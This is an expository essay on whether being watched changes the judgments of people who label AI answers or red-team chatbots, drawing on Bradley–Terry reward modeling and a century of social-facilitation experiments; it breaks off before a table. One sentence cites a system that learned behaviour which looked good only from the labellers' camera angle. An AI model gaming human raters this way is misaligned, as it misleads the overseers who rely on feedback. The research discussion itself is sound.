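# Do Observers Distort Human Feedback? Audience Effects in Preference Annotation and AI Red Teaming

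## How human feedback is collected and what an observer could change

Developers of chatbots and similar AI systems rely on people to tell them which outputs are good and which are dangerous. In preference annotation, a paid worker (an annotator) reads two answers to the same request and records which is better. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful or faulty output so that developers learn of weaknesses early. People doing this work are often observed, whether by a researcher on a video call, a supervisor, a colleague in the room, or software that logs the screen. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people can perform differently in front of others, a change they call an audience effect. If audience effects occur in annotation and red teaming, they may also affect the systems that developers build from the results.

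### From two answers to a trained system

For example, a chatbot generates two answers when somebody asks whether ibuprofen is safe alongside blood-pressure tablets. Answer A says yes in four confident paragraphs. Answer B warns in three sentences that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of those drugs. An annotator reads both on one screen and clicks on B. That click is the preference label, which records that this person, on this occasion, judged B better than A. Most datasets keep the label but no record of how the annotator reached it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three annotators, that also records how people read before they chose.

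Developers use annotators' choices to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this process into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow requests. Next, the developer collects preference labels and uses them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and people do not supply all the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists AI feedback and automatic verifiers as sources alongside annotators and experts. An observer of annotators can affect the feedback only where a person does the judging.

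The reward model gets from clicks to scores by way of a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of the two answers. Then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A. If A leads by one point, the chance rises to 73%, by two points to 88%, and by three points to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This amounts to logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, on score differences. Only the differences count, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

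A rater's choice between two answers does not record the reason for it. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, one comparison of two medical answers does not settle how much the rater valued caution and how much brevity. The reward model has to infer this from many comparisons, and anything that regularly accompanies the chosen answers can affect the scores, whether or not anybody meant to reward it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats feedback as a product of both people's preferences and the interface that collects them. An observer, like the interface, is part of the conditions under which feedback is collected.

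Developers also cannot count on noticing distorted feedback. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators did not notice that their recorded preferences had been swapped, and that reward models trained on the resulting unstable preferences showed no visible change in standard evaluation metrics.

### What a red-teaming session produces

The basic unit of red teaming is the attempt, usually a conversation with the system. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early and large study from the AI company Anthropic, describes 38,961 attempts by 324 American crowdworkers. For each attempt, the worker chose a topic, wrote a short plan of attack and talked with the system, typically for one to four turns. At every turn the screen showed two possible replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attempt's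 success from 0 to 4.

Such a session therefore produces a set of attempts, a verdict on each, and, in this design, preference labels. The researchers used the "more harmful" choices to train a model that scores harmlessness, then used that model to make other models safer. If an observer influences a red-teamer's judgment, that influence can enter training through the preference labels, just as it can with an annotator.

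Counts of successful attacks are less reliable than they look, because reviewers disagree about which attempts succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate each of 1,000 sampled attempts. Agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.49 once they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Automated judges also disagree. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight of them on the same 1,040 responses and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%.

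Smaller sessions can record more about each attempt. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities to draw out stereotypes about people like themselves. The participants had 45 minutes each and made 82 attempts in total, judging 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 failed. They rated harm on a four-point scale, with an extra option for cases too ambiguous to judge, and wrote down their reasons.

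### Four meanings of "being observed"

In the mildest case, the observer is someone like a colleague at the next desk who cannot see the annotator's screen, has no say over anyone's pay and gives no advice. Psychologists call this mere presence, and they have long argued over whether it changes performance on its own.

A supervisor who scores the work also gives the annotator a reason to worry about being judged. This worry, called evaluation apprehension, may make annotators more careful, but it may also lead them to choose the answer that is easier to defend, even if it isn't the better one.

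An observer can also push annotators towards a particular answer if they can guess the observer's opinion. For example, a researcher who built one of the two models may look pleased when it wins. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that labelers who learn of other people's preferences may move towards them, either because the known opinion serves as an anchor or because they want to avoid conflict. The survey also describes a 2020 text summarisation project in which researchers made their opinions easy to guess by giving labelers detailed instructions, an open line of communication and regular feedback. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Such close contact surely teaches labelers the task, but it also teaches them what the researchers like, and the agreement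 rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

Last, the observer may be a recording, which somebody may look at later. *The Science of Data Collection* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) recommends that AI researchers follow opinion surveys in keeping process data, such as mouse movements and the time spent on each screen, and in mixing in test items with known answers. Both practices help to catch careless work. Either can produce an audience effect only if the annotator knows or suspects that it is in use, so announced and hidden checks are different treatments even when the software is identical.

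Real sessions combine these elements. Kim and colleagues held theirs by video conference and recorded them in full, while researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress. They had good reasons for this setup, but it meant that participants were accompanied and recorded, and they may well have had views about what the researchers hoped to see. Evidence about one kind of observation may not apply to another. If an observer also explains the guidelines halfway through a session, any improvement that follows may be due entirely to the explanation.

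### Three ways feedback could get worse

Some annotation errors are random. A distracted annotator skips a sentence and clicks on the wrong answer, which sometimes favors A and sometimes B. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that can represent this, in which a coefficient β multiplies the score difference. An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a high β nearly always picks the better answer. If an onlooker's presence cut β from 1 to 0.5, an answer with a two-point lead would win 73% of comparisons instead of 88%. The better answer would still win most of the time, so a developer could recover the right order by collecting more labels.

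Systematic bias is worse than random error because the mistakes all lean the same way. Watched annotators might, for example, drift towards whichever answer sounds more confident. Confidence is a surface cue, an easily seen feature that can stand in for quality. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the arithmetic for annotators working under strain, and the same arithmetic applies to annotators under observation. If a fraction f of the labels comes from altered conditions, and those conditions shift the probability of a choice by δ, the whole dataset shifts by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels in the same way would only make the reward model more confident in that skewed split. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured δ for strain or for observers.

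Some evidence suggests that flaws in human labels do not always cancel out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which did not examine the effect of observation, found directional inconsistency in two existing datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

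The remaining harm is a narrower range of attempts, which mostly concerns red teaming. Even if every attempt in the log is genuine and every rating fair, the red-teamer may never have tried the strange or embarrassing attack that would have exposed something new. Such gaps also arise without an observer. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused one template for insults with different words filled in, and the released dataset lacked a class of role-play attacks that staff had found informally. Being watched gives a red-teamer who wants to look competent another reason to keep using attacks that work. That could even raise the success rate, the measure most researchers look at. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported a success rate and 11 measured the diversity of attacks.

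### What makes a judgment difficult

The hypothesis about observers depends on difficulty, so we need a way to measure difficulty before a session starts. Three properties are enough to define it.

Researchers can measure familiarity by counting the similar items a person has already handled. Familiarity can change within an hour. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study stalled at first and improved markedly after their first success, so the same task may be hard at the start of a session and fairly easy by the end.

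Comparisons also differ in how many cues the annotator must weigh. Choosing between a fluent answer and gibberish takes one glance. The two ibuprofen answers differ in accuracy, caution, length and tone, and some of these cues favor one answer while others favor the other.

The third property is whether the annotator can recognise a right answer. Wan and colleagues noticed while labelling that someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. When people cannot check an answer, they judge it by how it looks. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work in which annotators favoured assertive answers over factual ones for this reason, and an older case in which a system learned behaviour that looked good only from the labellers' camera angle.

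Disagreement between annotators is a poor substitute for these measures. People may disagree because an item is hard or because their tastes differ, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that preference annotation typically has no "true label" to settle the disagreement. On questions of pure taste, it makes little sense to ask whether an observer lowers accuracy, but one can still ask whether an observer changes people's choices, and in which direction.

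### The hypothesis

Laboratory research suggests that an audience improves people's performance on easy or practised tasks and worsens it on hard or new ones. If the same is true of human feedback, observation should improve the quality of feedback on easy items, help less as items get harder, and eventually reduce quality. Testing this requires comparing feedback given with and without an observer at each level of difficulty, using a measure of quality such as the share of labels that match a verified answer.

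Average accuracy alone is not enough to test this hypothesis, as an invented example shows. Suppose observation raises accuracy on easy comparisons from 95% to 97% and lowers it on hard ones from 65% to 60%. In a batch with five easy items for every two hard ones, the gain and the loss cancel. A developer who compared overall accuracy would conclude that observers make no difference, even though the labels got worse on the hard comparisons, where human judgment is hardest to replace. A drop of three points at every difficulty level would show that observers do harm, but it would count against this hypothesis.

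In the best-known account of audience effects, the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed in 1965 that an audience strengthens the dominant response, meaning whatever a person is most likely to do in that situation, right or wrong. For an annotator comparing two answers that are hard to check, the dominant response may well be to pick the longer or more assured one. For a red-teamer, it may be to repeat the attack that worked last time. If so, observation on hard items would systematically bias labels and narrow the range of attacks tried, rather than only add noise. This is an inference from theory, and it fits some kinds of observer better than others. An observer whose opinion annotators can guess could pull labels towards that opinion on easy items too, though probably less than on hard ones.

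Nobody appears to have tested any of this directly. A search of preprints in December 2026 found no study that randomly assigned annotators or red-teamers to watched and unwatched sessions and compared what they produced, though it could have missed a test published only in a journal. The closest match was the paper by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, which proposes a hypothesis about strain and a plan for auditing it but reports no experiment. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 works and identifies thirteen dimensions on which red-teaming instructions vary. These include length, examples, incentives and whether people work at the same time, but not whether anyone is watching.

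## Laboratory experiments on performance in front of an audience

By the 1930s psychologists had found that the presence of other people improved performance on some tasks and impaired it on others. People did better in company at multiplying, producing chains of associated words and keeping a stylus on a moving target, but worse at memorising nonsense syllables and learning a maze by touch. The field calls both effects "social facilitation", a confusing name for impairment. J. F. Dashiell reviewed this work in 1935 and could not say when to expect either effect. Interest faded until Zajonc's 1965 article offered a rule that covered both, as Seitchik, Brown and Harkins recount in the handbook chapter *Social Facilitation* (2015).

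### Zajonc's argument

Zajonc held that the mere presence of other people raises a person's arousal, then called "drive." He reasoned that other people are unpredictable, so a person in their company has to be ready to respond to whatever they do.

Arousal then strengthens the dominant response at the expense of weaker ones. Zajonc took this step from Kenneth Spence's learning theory, in which the tendency to make a response equals habit strength multiplied by drive. If two competing habits have strengths of 5 and 2, doubling drive from 1 to 2 widens the stronger habit's lead from 3 to 6.

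An audience helps when the dominant response is right, as it usually is on an easy or well-practised task. Early in learning, the dominant response is usually wrong, so an audience makes the learner repeat the mistake. With practice the right response becomes dominant, and an audience that slowed the beginner will speed up the same person later.

*Social Facilitation of Dominant and Subordinate Responses* (Zajonc and Sales, 1966) tested whether arousal strengthens habitual responses. Students first practiced pronouncing ten made-up words, some only once and others up to sixteen times. They then sat in a dim cubicle while the experimenter flashed slides and asked which word each one showed. On 124 of the 164 trials, the slide held only irregular black lines, so the students had to guess. Fifteen students did the task alone, and fifteen did it while two strangers watched silently from a few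 feet away.

Everyone favoured the words they had practised most, but the watched students did so more strongly. The slope relating guesses to practice was 0.67 with an audience and 0.31 without one. A slope of 0 would mean people guessed all the words equally often, and a slope of about 1 would mean they guessed them in proportion to practice. With 30 students, the difference was only just statistically significant.

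For feedback on AI answers, this is the most suggestive of the early experiments. An annotator who can't tell which of two answers is true is in much the same position as a student looking at black lines. There was nothing on the slide to get right, and the audience still changed what people said. (Experiments on opinions pursue the same idea with more natural material.)

### The size of the effect

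*Social facilitation* (Bond and Titus, 1983) pooled 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants. In the typical experiment, the presence of others had a small effect, explaining between 0.3% and 3% of the variance in performance. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the better-performing condition would outscore a random person from the other 53 to 60 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

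The presence of others made people faster and slightly more accurate on simple tasks, but slower and less accurate on complex ones. Bond and Titus warned that the small gain in accuracy might not survive the "file drawer" problem. Researchers who find no difference often don't publish the result, so the published average runs too high. It takes fewer missing null results to erase a small average effect than a large one. Simple tasks also leave little room for improvement, since someone who already gets 95% right can gain at most five percentage points from an audience but can lose many more.

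This asymmetry matters for annotation because a preference label records a verdict, not how fast the annotator reached it. Apart from speed, the evidence that observers harm performance on hard items is firmer than the evidence that they improve it on easy ones. A developer who has a supervisor sit in, in the hope of getting more careful labels on routine comparisons, is relying on the weakest of the four results.

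Later work on cognitive testing is consistent with these findings. Across 62 studies with 4,405 participants, people scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower with an observer present, and the difference was largest on attention, learning and delayed recall. It also varied with the number of observers and whether the person could see them.

Zajonc's first step, that company always raises arousal, has held up less well than the pattern it was supposed to explain. Bond and Titus found that company raised physiological arousal only when people were doing something complex. Kushnir (1981), in *The status of arousal in recent social facilitation literature*, concluded that in most studies arousal was related to neither the audience nor performance, and attributed this partly to a crude model of arousal. In a 1999 experiment, Jim Blascovich and colleagues measured the heart and blood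 vessels in more detail. An audience produced a pattern associated with challenge during a well-learned task and one associated with threat during an unlearned task, while people working alone showed no change. This supports a link between company and bodily state, but not the single, general arousal of the 1965 theory. As Seitchik and colleagues note, it also leaves open whether the bodily change causes the change in performance or only accompanies it.

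### Was anybody really alone?

Zajonc held that the mere presence of other people strengthens habitual responses. Cottrell, Sekerak and colleagues (1968) doubted this and repeated the guessing task with an extra condition in *Social Facilitation of Dominant Responses by the Presence of an Audience*. Fifteen students guessed alone, fifteen guessed in front of two attentive spectators, and fifteen guessed beside two blindfolded people who were supposedly adapting their eyes to the dark for a later experiment on colour. The attentive spectators strengthened habitual guesses about as much as in the earlier study, but the blindfolded pair made no reliable difference. When a word was actually legible, all three groups read it equally well.

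Nickolas Cottrell proposed that people learn from experience that audiences bring praise or blame, and that the prospect of judgment is what arouses them. This explanation applies the idea of evaluation apprehension to audience effects. The experiment supports it, since the slope was 0.49 in front of an audience but only 0.29 beside the blindfolded pair and 0.26 alone. However, fifteen people per group is too few to show that blindfolded company has no effect at all.

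A bigger problem with this literature is that participants described as "alone" often were not. In 96 of the 241 studies that Bond and Titus pooled, the experimenter stayed in the room with the "alone" participant, and in 52 of those the participant could see the experimenter. These studies compare people who have some company with people who have more. If the first observer has a larger effect than additional ones, the pooled figures understate the effect of going from no observer to one.

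In 1993, Bernard Guerin searched 313 studies for better-controlled tests of mere presence. He kept the 18 that met twelve criteria, including the experimenter's absence from the room. Eleven of the 18 found an effect. Seitchik and colleagues consider this selection too lenient, because most participants knew the experimenter would look at their results afterwards. By their count, only four of the published experiments in the selection measured performance and minimized the prospect of evaluation, and all four found an effect of mere presence.

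In one of the four experiments, reported in *The Effect of Mere Presence on Social Facilitation*, Markus (1978) told 45 male students that they were about to take part in a group experiment and had to dress alike for it. Each went into a waiting room, took off his shoes and put on large socks, oversized tennis shoes and a lab coat that tied at the back. Ten minutes later the experimenter announced that the others had not turned up, and the student changed back. An assistant behind a curtained one-way mirror timed the dressing and undressing, and no student suspected that this was the task being studied.

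Some students had the waiting room to themselves. Others shared it with a man who sat facing away and repaired a piece of apparatus, or with a man who watched them. Students took an average of 28.9 seconds per step to handle the unfamiliar clothes when alone, 32.7 with the repairman and 33.9 with the watcher. They handled their own shoes about three seconds faster with the repairman there than when alone. The presence of a stranger with his back turned was enough to change their speed, and being watched added little that was statistically reliable.

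In two more of the four experiments, the psychologist Stephen Harkins had people work alone or side by side, either expecting evaluation or not. On two simple tasks, working side by side and expecting evaluation each improved performance, and the gains added up. In later experiments, evaluation by a co-worker added to the effect of evaluation by the experimenter. Mere presence and evaluation apprehension can operate at the same time, so it seems wrong to treat them as competing explanations.

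A contaminated control group is a serious flaw in a test of theory, but it matters less for annotation, because no annotator is ever alone in Markus's sense. The software saves every click, and the annotator knows that the company will use the work and may check it. The practical comparison is between people whose work someone may look at later and people whom someone is watching now. Most of the 241 studies made something like that comparison, whether or not the experimenters meant to.

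### What is the watched person doing?

Psychologists agree more about the pattern than about its cause. They disagree even about whether people who fail at a hard task while being watched are trying too hard or have stopped trying.

Drive theorists, including Cottrell, think that people who do worse in front of an audience are trying harder and so produce the wrong response more forcefully. Charles Bond proposed in 1982 that people do try, but that fear of an embarrassing failure interferes with their thinking. Charles Carver and Michael Scheier suggested in 1981 that an audience makes people compare their performance with a standard, and that those who see little chance of reaching it give up.

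Robert Baron proposed in 1986 that an onlooker competes with the task for attention, and that the resulting overload makes people concentrate on a few central cues. This narrower focus helps if the task depends on only a few cues and hurts if it depends on many. Baron therefore expects an audience to help with unfamiliar tasks that involve only one or two cues, whereas Zajonc expects it to hurt.

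Harkins argued in 2006 that psychologists had built theories for decades without examining closely how people do the tasks. He started with the Remote Associates Test (RAT), a puzzle in which participants see three words and have to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "lapse", "elephant" and "vivid", the answer is "memory". The results followed the classic pattern, in which people who expected the experimenter to evaluate them solved more of the easy puzzles than other participants and fewer of the hard ones.

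People usually try to solve such a puzzle by taking one of the words and thinking of others closely related to it. This works on easy items because the answer is closely related to at least one of the three words, as "memory" is to "elephant". People who expect to be evaluated try more candidates and so solve more of these items.

The answer to "note", "river" and "blood" is "bank", which hardly anyone thinks of on seeing "note". But each of the three words faintly activates "bank" in memory, and without interference these signals add up until the answer seems to come to mind on its own. Actively testing close associates interferes because each strong candidate suppresses the weak ones, so the person who works hardest through the obvious candidates is the least likely to find "bank".

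This analysis counts against several of the rival accounts. People under evaluation failed on hard puzzles because of the effort they made, so they had not given up. They approached easy and hard puzzles in the same way, which is difficult to reconcile with worry that arises only when failure seems likely. They tested more associates than other people did, but narrowed attention did not lead them to think of closer ones.

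The RAT resembles red teaming more than annotation because both require people to come up with ideas. Trying twenty variations on a familiar attack while a supervisor watches may keep a red-teamer from thinking of an unusual one that would have worked. Nobody has run that experiment, and red-teamers can learn from the AI system's responses, while the RAT gives no hints. But the RAT result shows how diligence could narrow the range of attacks even if the red-teamer isn't embarrassed and doesn't take shortcuts.

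### When effort leads to correction

Harkins's explanation, the mere-effort account, is that the prospect of evaluation makes people want to do well. This strengthens the dominant response, as Zajonc said, but it also leads people to correct a wrong response if they recognise it as wrong, know the right one and have time to give it. On the RAT, people may well recognise that a candidate answer is wrong, but they don't know the right one. The RAT therefore cannot distinguish mere effort from ordinary drive theory.

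The Stroop task can. Participants see a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as "red" in green ink, and have to name the ink. The dominant response is to read the word. Here everyone knows at once that "red" is wrong and "green" is right, and needs only a moment to suppress the habit. McFall, Jamieson and Harkins varied the length of that moment in 2009. The accounts make different predictions about how people who expect evaluation will do, compared with people who do not:

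| | One second or less to answer | Two seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drive, including evaluation apprehension | Worse | Worse |
| Narrowed attention | Better | Better |
| Mere effort | Worse | Better |
| Observed result | Worse | Better |

People under evaluation made more errors when they had a second or less to respond, but with two seconds they outperformed people who were not being evaluated. The same distinction reconciles older Stroop studies that had seemed to contradict one another. Those that gave people one second and counted errors found that pressure hurt performance, while those that measured how long people took found that it helped.

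McFall and colleagues also tracked people's eyes in a task where a flash appears on one side of the screen and the target on the other. People reflexively look at the flash. Those under evaluation did so more often than the others, but they corrected themselves faster and identified the target sooner, with no loss of accuracy. Without the eye tracking, these results would have looked like evidence that evaluation helps people ignore distractions.

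This evidence calls for caution because Harkins co-wrote the handbook chapter that presents it, and much of it comes from his own group. Some results also do not fit. In 2012, Maria Augustinova and Ludovic Ferrand added colour-related words to the Stroop task, such as "sky" printed in green ink. These words slowed people down whether or not they had company, so people were evidently still reading them, which counts against the idea that company narrows attention to the ink. But company did not speed people up on these words or on neutral ones, although the mere-effort account predicts that it should. A set of 2014 experiments by Normand, Bouquet and Croizet favours a revised attention theory, in which people under evaluation filter out irrelevant signals, but the dispute is unresolved. Seitchik and colleagues reply that the distracting signal in the main experiment was too weak to count as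 a dominant response. In their own baseline sample of 21 students, people looked at it on only about a quarter of the trials where it pointed the wrong way.

All of these experiments varied either whether participants expected to be evaluated or whether another person was present, and the tasks took seconds, whereas an annotator may spend ten minutes on a comparison. On the mere-effort account, the extra time should help only if the annotator can find out which answer is right.

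### Replications and observers on a screen

Norman Triplett's 1898 experiment is usually credited with starting the field. He had children wind fishing reels alone and in pairs, and he reported on 40 of them. Twenty sped up in company, ten slowed down and ten hardly changed. Michael Strube later reanalysed these figures and found almost no statistical support for an effect. In *A replication of Triplett's 'social facilitation experiment'*, McHugh, Griffin and colleagues (2025) tested 445 Irish schoolchildren in a Registered Report, a format in which the journal accepts the plan before data collection begins. The children took 58.4 seconds to complete the course alone and 55.0 seconds together.

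Part of that gap is due to practice, since every child wound alone first and in company last. On the second trial, when half the pairs wound together and the other children wound alone, the difference was 1.4 seconds. On the third, after the groups swapped, it was 0.8 seconds. McHugh and colleagues think the effect of company carried over, so children who had just wound beside somebody kept up their pace when alone. If the same happens to annotators, someone who was watched in the morning is not a reliable example of an unwatched annotator in the afternoon.

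The replication used an easy task, winding a reel, so it did not test Zajonc's prediction that the presence of others impairs performance on difficult tasks. It also cannot separate the effect of others' presence from the effect of competing with them, as Vaughan, Grady and colleagues point out in *Social Facilitation*, an overview that two of the replicators helped revise.

In 1969 Zajonc and colleagues reported that cockroaches ran down a straight runway faster, and got through a maze more slowly, when other cockroaches were present. This seemed to strongly support the idea that the mere presence of others affects performance, since cockroaches presumably don't worry about their reputation. Halfmann, Bredehöft and Häusser (2020), in *Replicating Roaches*, repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan. Their cockroaches were slower on both courses when others were present, and difficulty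 did not reliably change the effect. This removes a well-known argument for a basic mechanism common to many species, although we can infer little from it about people reading text.

Van Meurs, Greve and Strauss reviewed 82 studies of human movement, with 7,008 participants, covering more than a century. The presence of other people generally improved performance on tasks that depend on physical condition, such as strength or stamina. Results varied for tasks that require coordination under time pressure or demands for precision. The reviewers favour a capacity explanation, in which other people take up attention that a demanding task needs. They too stress the influence of the experimenter's presence.

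Annotators and red-teamers are often observed through a screen, but evidence on the effects of this is limited. In *Deconstructing Mere Presence and Audience Effect During Videoconferencing*, Sutskova, Senju and Smith (2025) had 27 people solve visual puzzles at home during a video call. The researcher appeared as an animated figure that copied the researcher's movements. Participants switched their cameras and screen-sharing on and off between blocks. They got 78.0% of the hard puzzles right with their own camera on and 74.8% with it off. Sharing the screen made correct answers to easy puzzles about 50 milliseconds faster. Being able to see the researcher's figure made no difference.

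A gain on hard items is the opposite of what Zajonc's rule predicts. The mere-effort account could explain it, since participants knew the rule for solving each puzzle and could check an answer if they were quick. But this explanation is post hoc, and the sample is small. Neither the effect of the camera nor that of screen-sharing depended significantly on difficulty. Participants also saw themselves whenever the camera was on, so the gain may come from self-consciousness rather than from being watched by the researcher.

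The evidence on computer-generated observers is even less settled. Sterna, Strojny and Rębilas (2019), in *Can Virtual Observers Affect Our Behavior?*, found 13 experiments, only one of which showed both better performance on simple tasks and worse performance on complex ones. On average, as expected, performance rose by 0.18 standard deviations on simple tasks and fell by 0.18 on complex ones, but both margins of error included zero. In one experiment, virtual onlookers impaired performance on a new task only if participants believed that real people controlled them. In another, a virtual onlooker impaired performance as much as a human one, even though participants knew that a computer controlled it. These experiments leave open whether monitoring software counts as an audience.

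Averages may also hide opposite reactions to an audience, as Triplett's figures already suggested. Liad Uziel's 2007 meta-analysis of personality studies found that the presence of others tends to help outgoing, self-confident people and hinder those who are anxious or have low self-esteem. If a team of annotators included both kinds of people, its average accuracy might stay the same under observation even though some members got better and others got worse.

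### A hard comparison of two AI answers

In the earlier example, an annotator compares two answers about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets. Answer A is long, confident and wrong, while answer B is short, cautious and right. Suppose the annotator has no medical training, usually trusts the longer, more confident answer, and now has a supervisor watching.

Under Zajonc's theory, the annotator becomes more likely to choose A. Drive acts much like β in the Bradley–Terry formula, except that it multiplies differences in habit strength rather than quality. Annotators with the same habit would therefore become more consistent when watched and agree with one another more often, but they would choose the right answer less often. A developer who judged label quality by agreement would conclude that the labels had improved. Zajonc would expect the same effect even from a colleague who could not see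 the screen, whereas Cottrell would expect it only from someone who could judge the annotator's work.

If Baron is right, an observer's effect depends on which cues the annotator treats as central. An annotator who judges by length and tone will attend to them even more closely when watched, and may miss the sentence about drugs that ibuprofen weakens. But if the guidelines tell annotators to look for safety warnings first, the same narrowing of attention could lead them to ignore length and tone and favour B.

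An annotator who gives up, as Carver and Scheier would predict, should spend less time on the comparison. The annotator may then choose almost at random, or choose A because it looks better at a glance. On Bond's account, a worried annotator would keep trying, but with less attention to spare. Worry alone gives no reason to prefer A, so random error is more likely, unless the annotator judges by appearance to finish sooner.

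These accounts also disagree about which aspect of difficulty matters. For Zajonc it is familiarity, for Baron it is the number of cues, and for Harkins it matters most whether the annotator can recognise a right answer. Harkins's account has the best evidence about what people do under evaluation, from the Stroop and eye-tracking results, though those tasks were much quicker and simpler than annotation. On this account, being watched strengthens both the annotator's initial pull towards A and their wish to get the answer right. If they have only the two texts, they spend the extra effort rereading them, and A still reads better. An annotator who also has a drug reference and time to use it should choose B more often when watched than when working unobserved.

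## Experiments on ratings and opinions that have no correct answer

Many of the comparisons that annotators make have no right answer, unlike the ibuprofen comparison, which a pharmacist could settle. Suppose two chatbots each write a wedding toast, one funny and one sentimental. If 62 of 100 annotators prefer the sentimental toast when they work unobserved, and 71 of 100 prefer it in front of a researcher, a checker could not mark any of those choices wrong. Laboratory researchers usually measure errors, puzzles solved or time taken, and only time applies to a comparison like this.

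The difference still matters to a developer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 62% share means the sentimental toast scores about 0.5 points higher, and a 71% share means it scores about 0.9 points higher. A reward model trained on the labels with the 71% share would train the language model more strongly towards sentiment.

Whether that counts as a distortion depends on which condition we treat as the standard. People mostly read a chatbot's answers alone, which is a reason to trust the choices annotators make alone. But an annotator who expects to explain a choice may read both toasts more carefully, and a developer may want the more carefully considered choice.

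### Favourite numbers

Zajonc's theory predicts that company strengthens a person's dominant response, even when no response is correct. Platania and Moran (2001), in *Social Facilitation as a Function of the Mere Presence of Others*, tested this on American undergraduates, who looked at squares on a wall and called out numbers for their relative sizes. People doing this tend to favor numbers they like. Some of the students worked alone, and others had a fellow student present. The setup made it hard to pay direct attention to that person. The students with company gave their preferred numbers significantly more often.

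Platania and Moran concluded that mere presence was at work, because nobody wins approval by saying a favourite number. That conclusion is a little hasty, since the relative size of a square is a fact, and a student could worry about misjudging it in front of a classmate. On Cottrell's account, that worry would itself strengthen habits, so the result need not conflict with what Cottrell and colleagues found using blindfolded company. Under either explanation, people with company relied more on their favourite numbers, a habit unrelated to the squares on the wall.

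### Stronger likes and dislikes

Company can also change how people rate someone else. In *Social Facilitation and Impression Formation* (Thomas, Skitka and colleagues, 2002), an experimenter tried to make either a very good or a very bad impression. Participants met this experimenter alone or with two confederates who posed as fellow participants. They completed some phrases, which they thought was the point of the study, and then rated the experimenter, supposedly for the department's records. The experimenter left the room, and the participants put their unsigned ratings in envelopes and dropped them into a box full of other envelopes. Participants who had company rated the pleasant experimenter higher, and the unpleasant one lower, than those who had been alone.

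The anonymity makes it unlikely that participants were trying to please anybody, and Seitchik and colleagues count the result as evidence for mere presence. But the ratings may have moved apart because someone who sees an experimenter being rude to three people has better evidence of rudeness than someone who sees it happen once. If so, a colleague at the next desk should not make an annotator's ratings more extreme, because the colleague's presence adds no information about the answers on the screen.

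The two results also imply different effects on annotators. An annotator whose favourite number is 5 should give more 5s in company if Platania and Moran's result carries over, and more 1s and 7s if the result of Thomas and colleagues does. Perhaps people rate by their impression when it is vivid and by habit when it isn't. The unpleasant experimenter made an impression, whereas a square on a wall gives people little to feel strongly about. Neither experiment tested this explanation or compared easy judgments with hard ones.

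Another person's presence can also affect what people think of the tool they are using. *Mere presence, gender, and reactions to computers* describes an experiment in which 80 college students did a difficult computer task with or without another person present. Among women with little computer experience, those with someone present performed worse and expressed more negative attitudes towards computers. An annotator who struggles in front of a supervisor might similarly come to dislike the chatbot, which would lower its scores on an absolute scale, such as helpfulness from 1 to 7. Preference labels should be less affected, because the annotator would think less of both answers and can still rank them in the same order.

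### Answering to someone with opinions

The observers in these experiments didn't ask for explanations, but a supervisor or researcher may well do so. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself to somebody "accountability". In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces biases in judgment, when it amplifies them, and whether it changes what people think or only what they say they think. In a later review, Hall (2015) notes that accountability can either reduce or amplify biases, and cites work linking it to flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping.

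Philip Tetlock said in a 2017 interview in Government Executive that most forms of accountability do not benefit judgment. For accountability to help, people must know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision. They must also respect the audience without knowing its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to defend their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Of these, some knew their partner was liberal, some knew their partner was conservative, and some knew nothing about their partner's views.

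Half of the design had participants write down their private thoughts on each issue before they stated an attitude, and half reversed the order. Coders then scored the thoughts for complexity. A score of 1 means that the writer saw only one side of the issue, and a score of 3 means that the writer recognised at least two perspectives without connecting them. The averages were as follows, with higher attitude scores meaning more liberal views on a seven-point scale:

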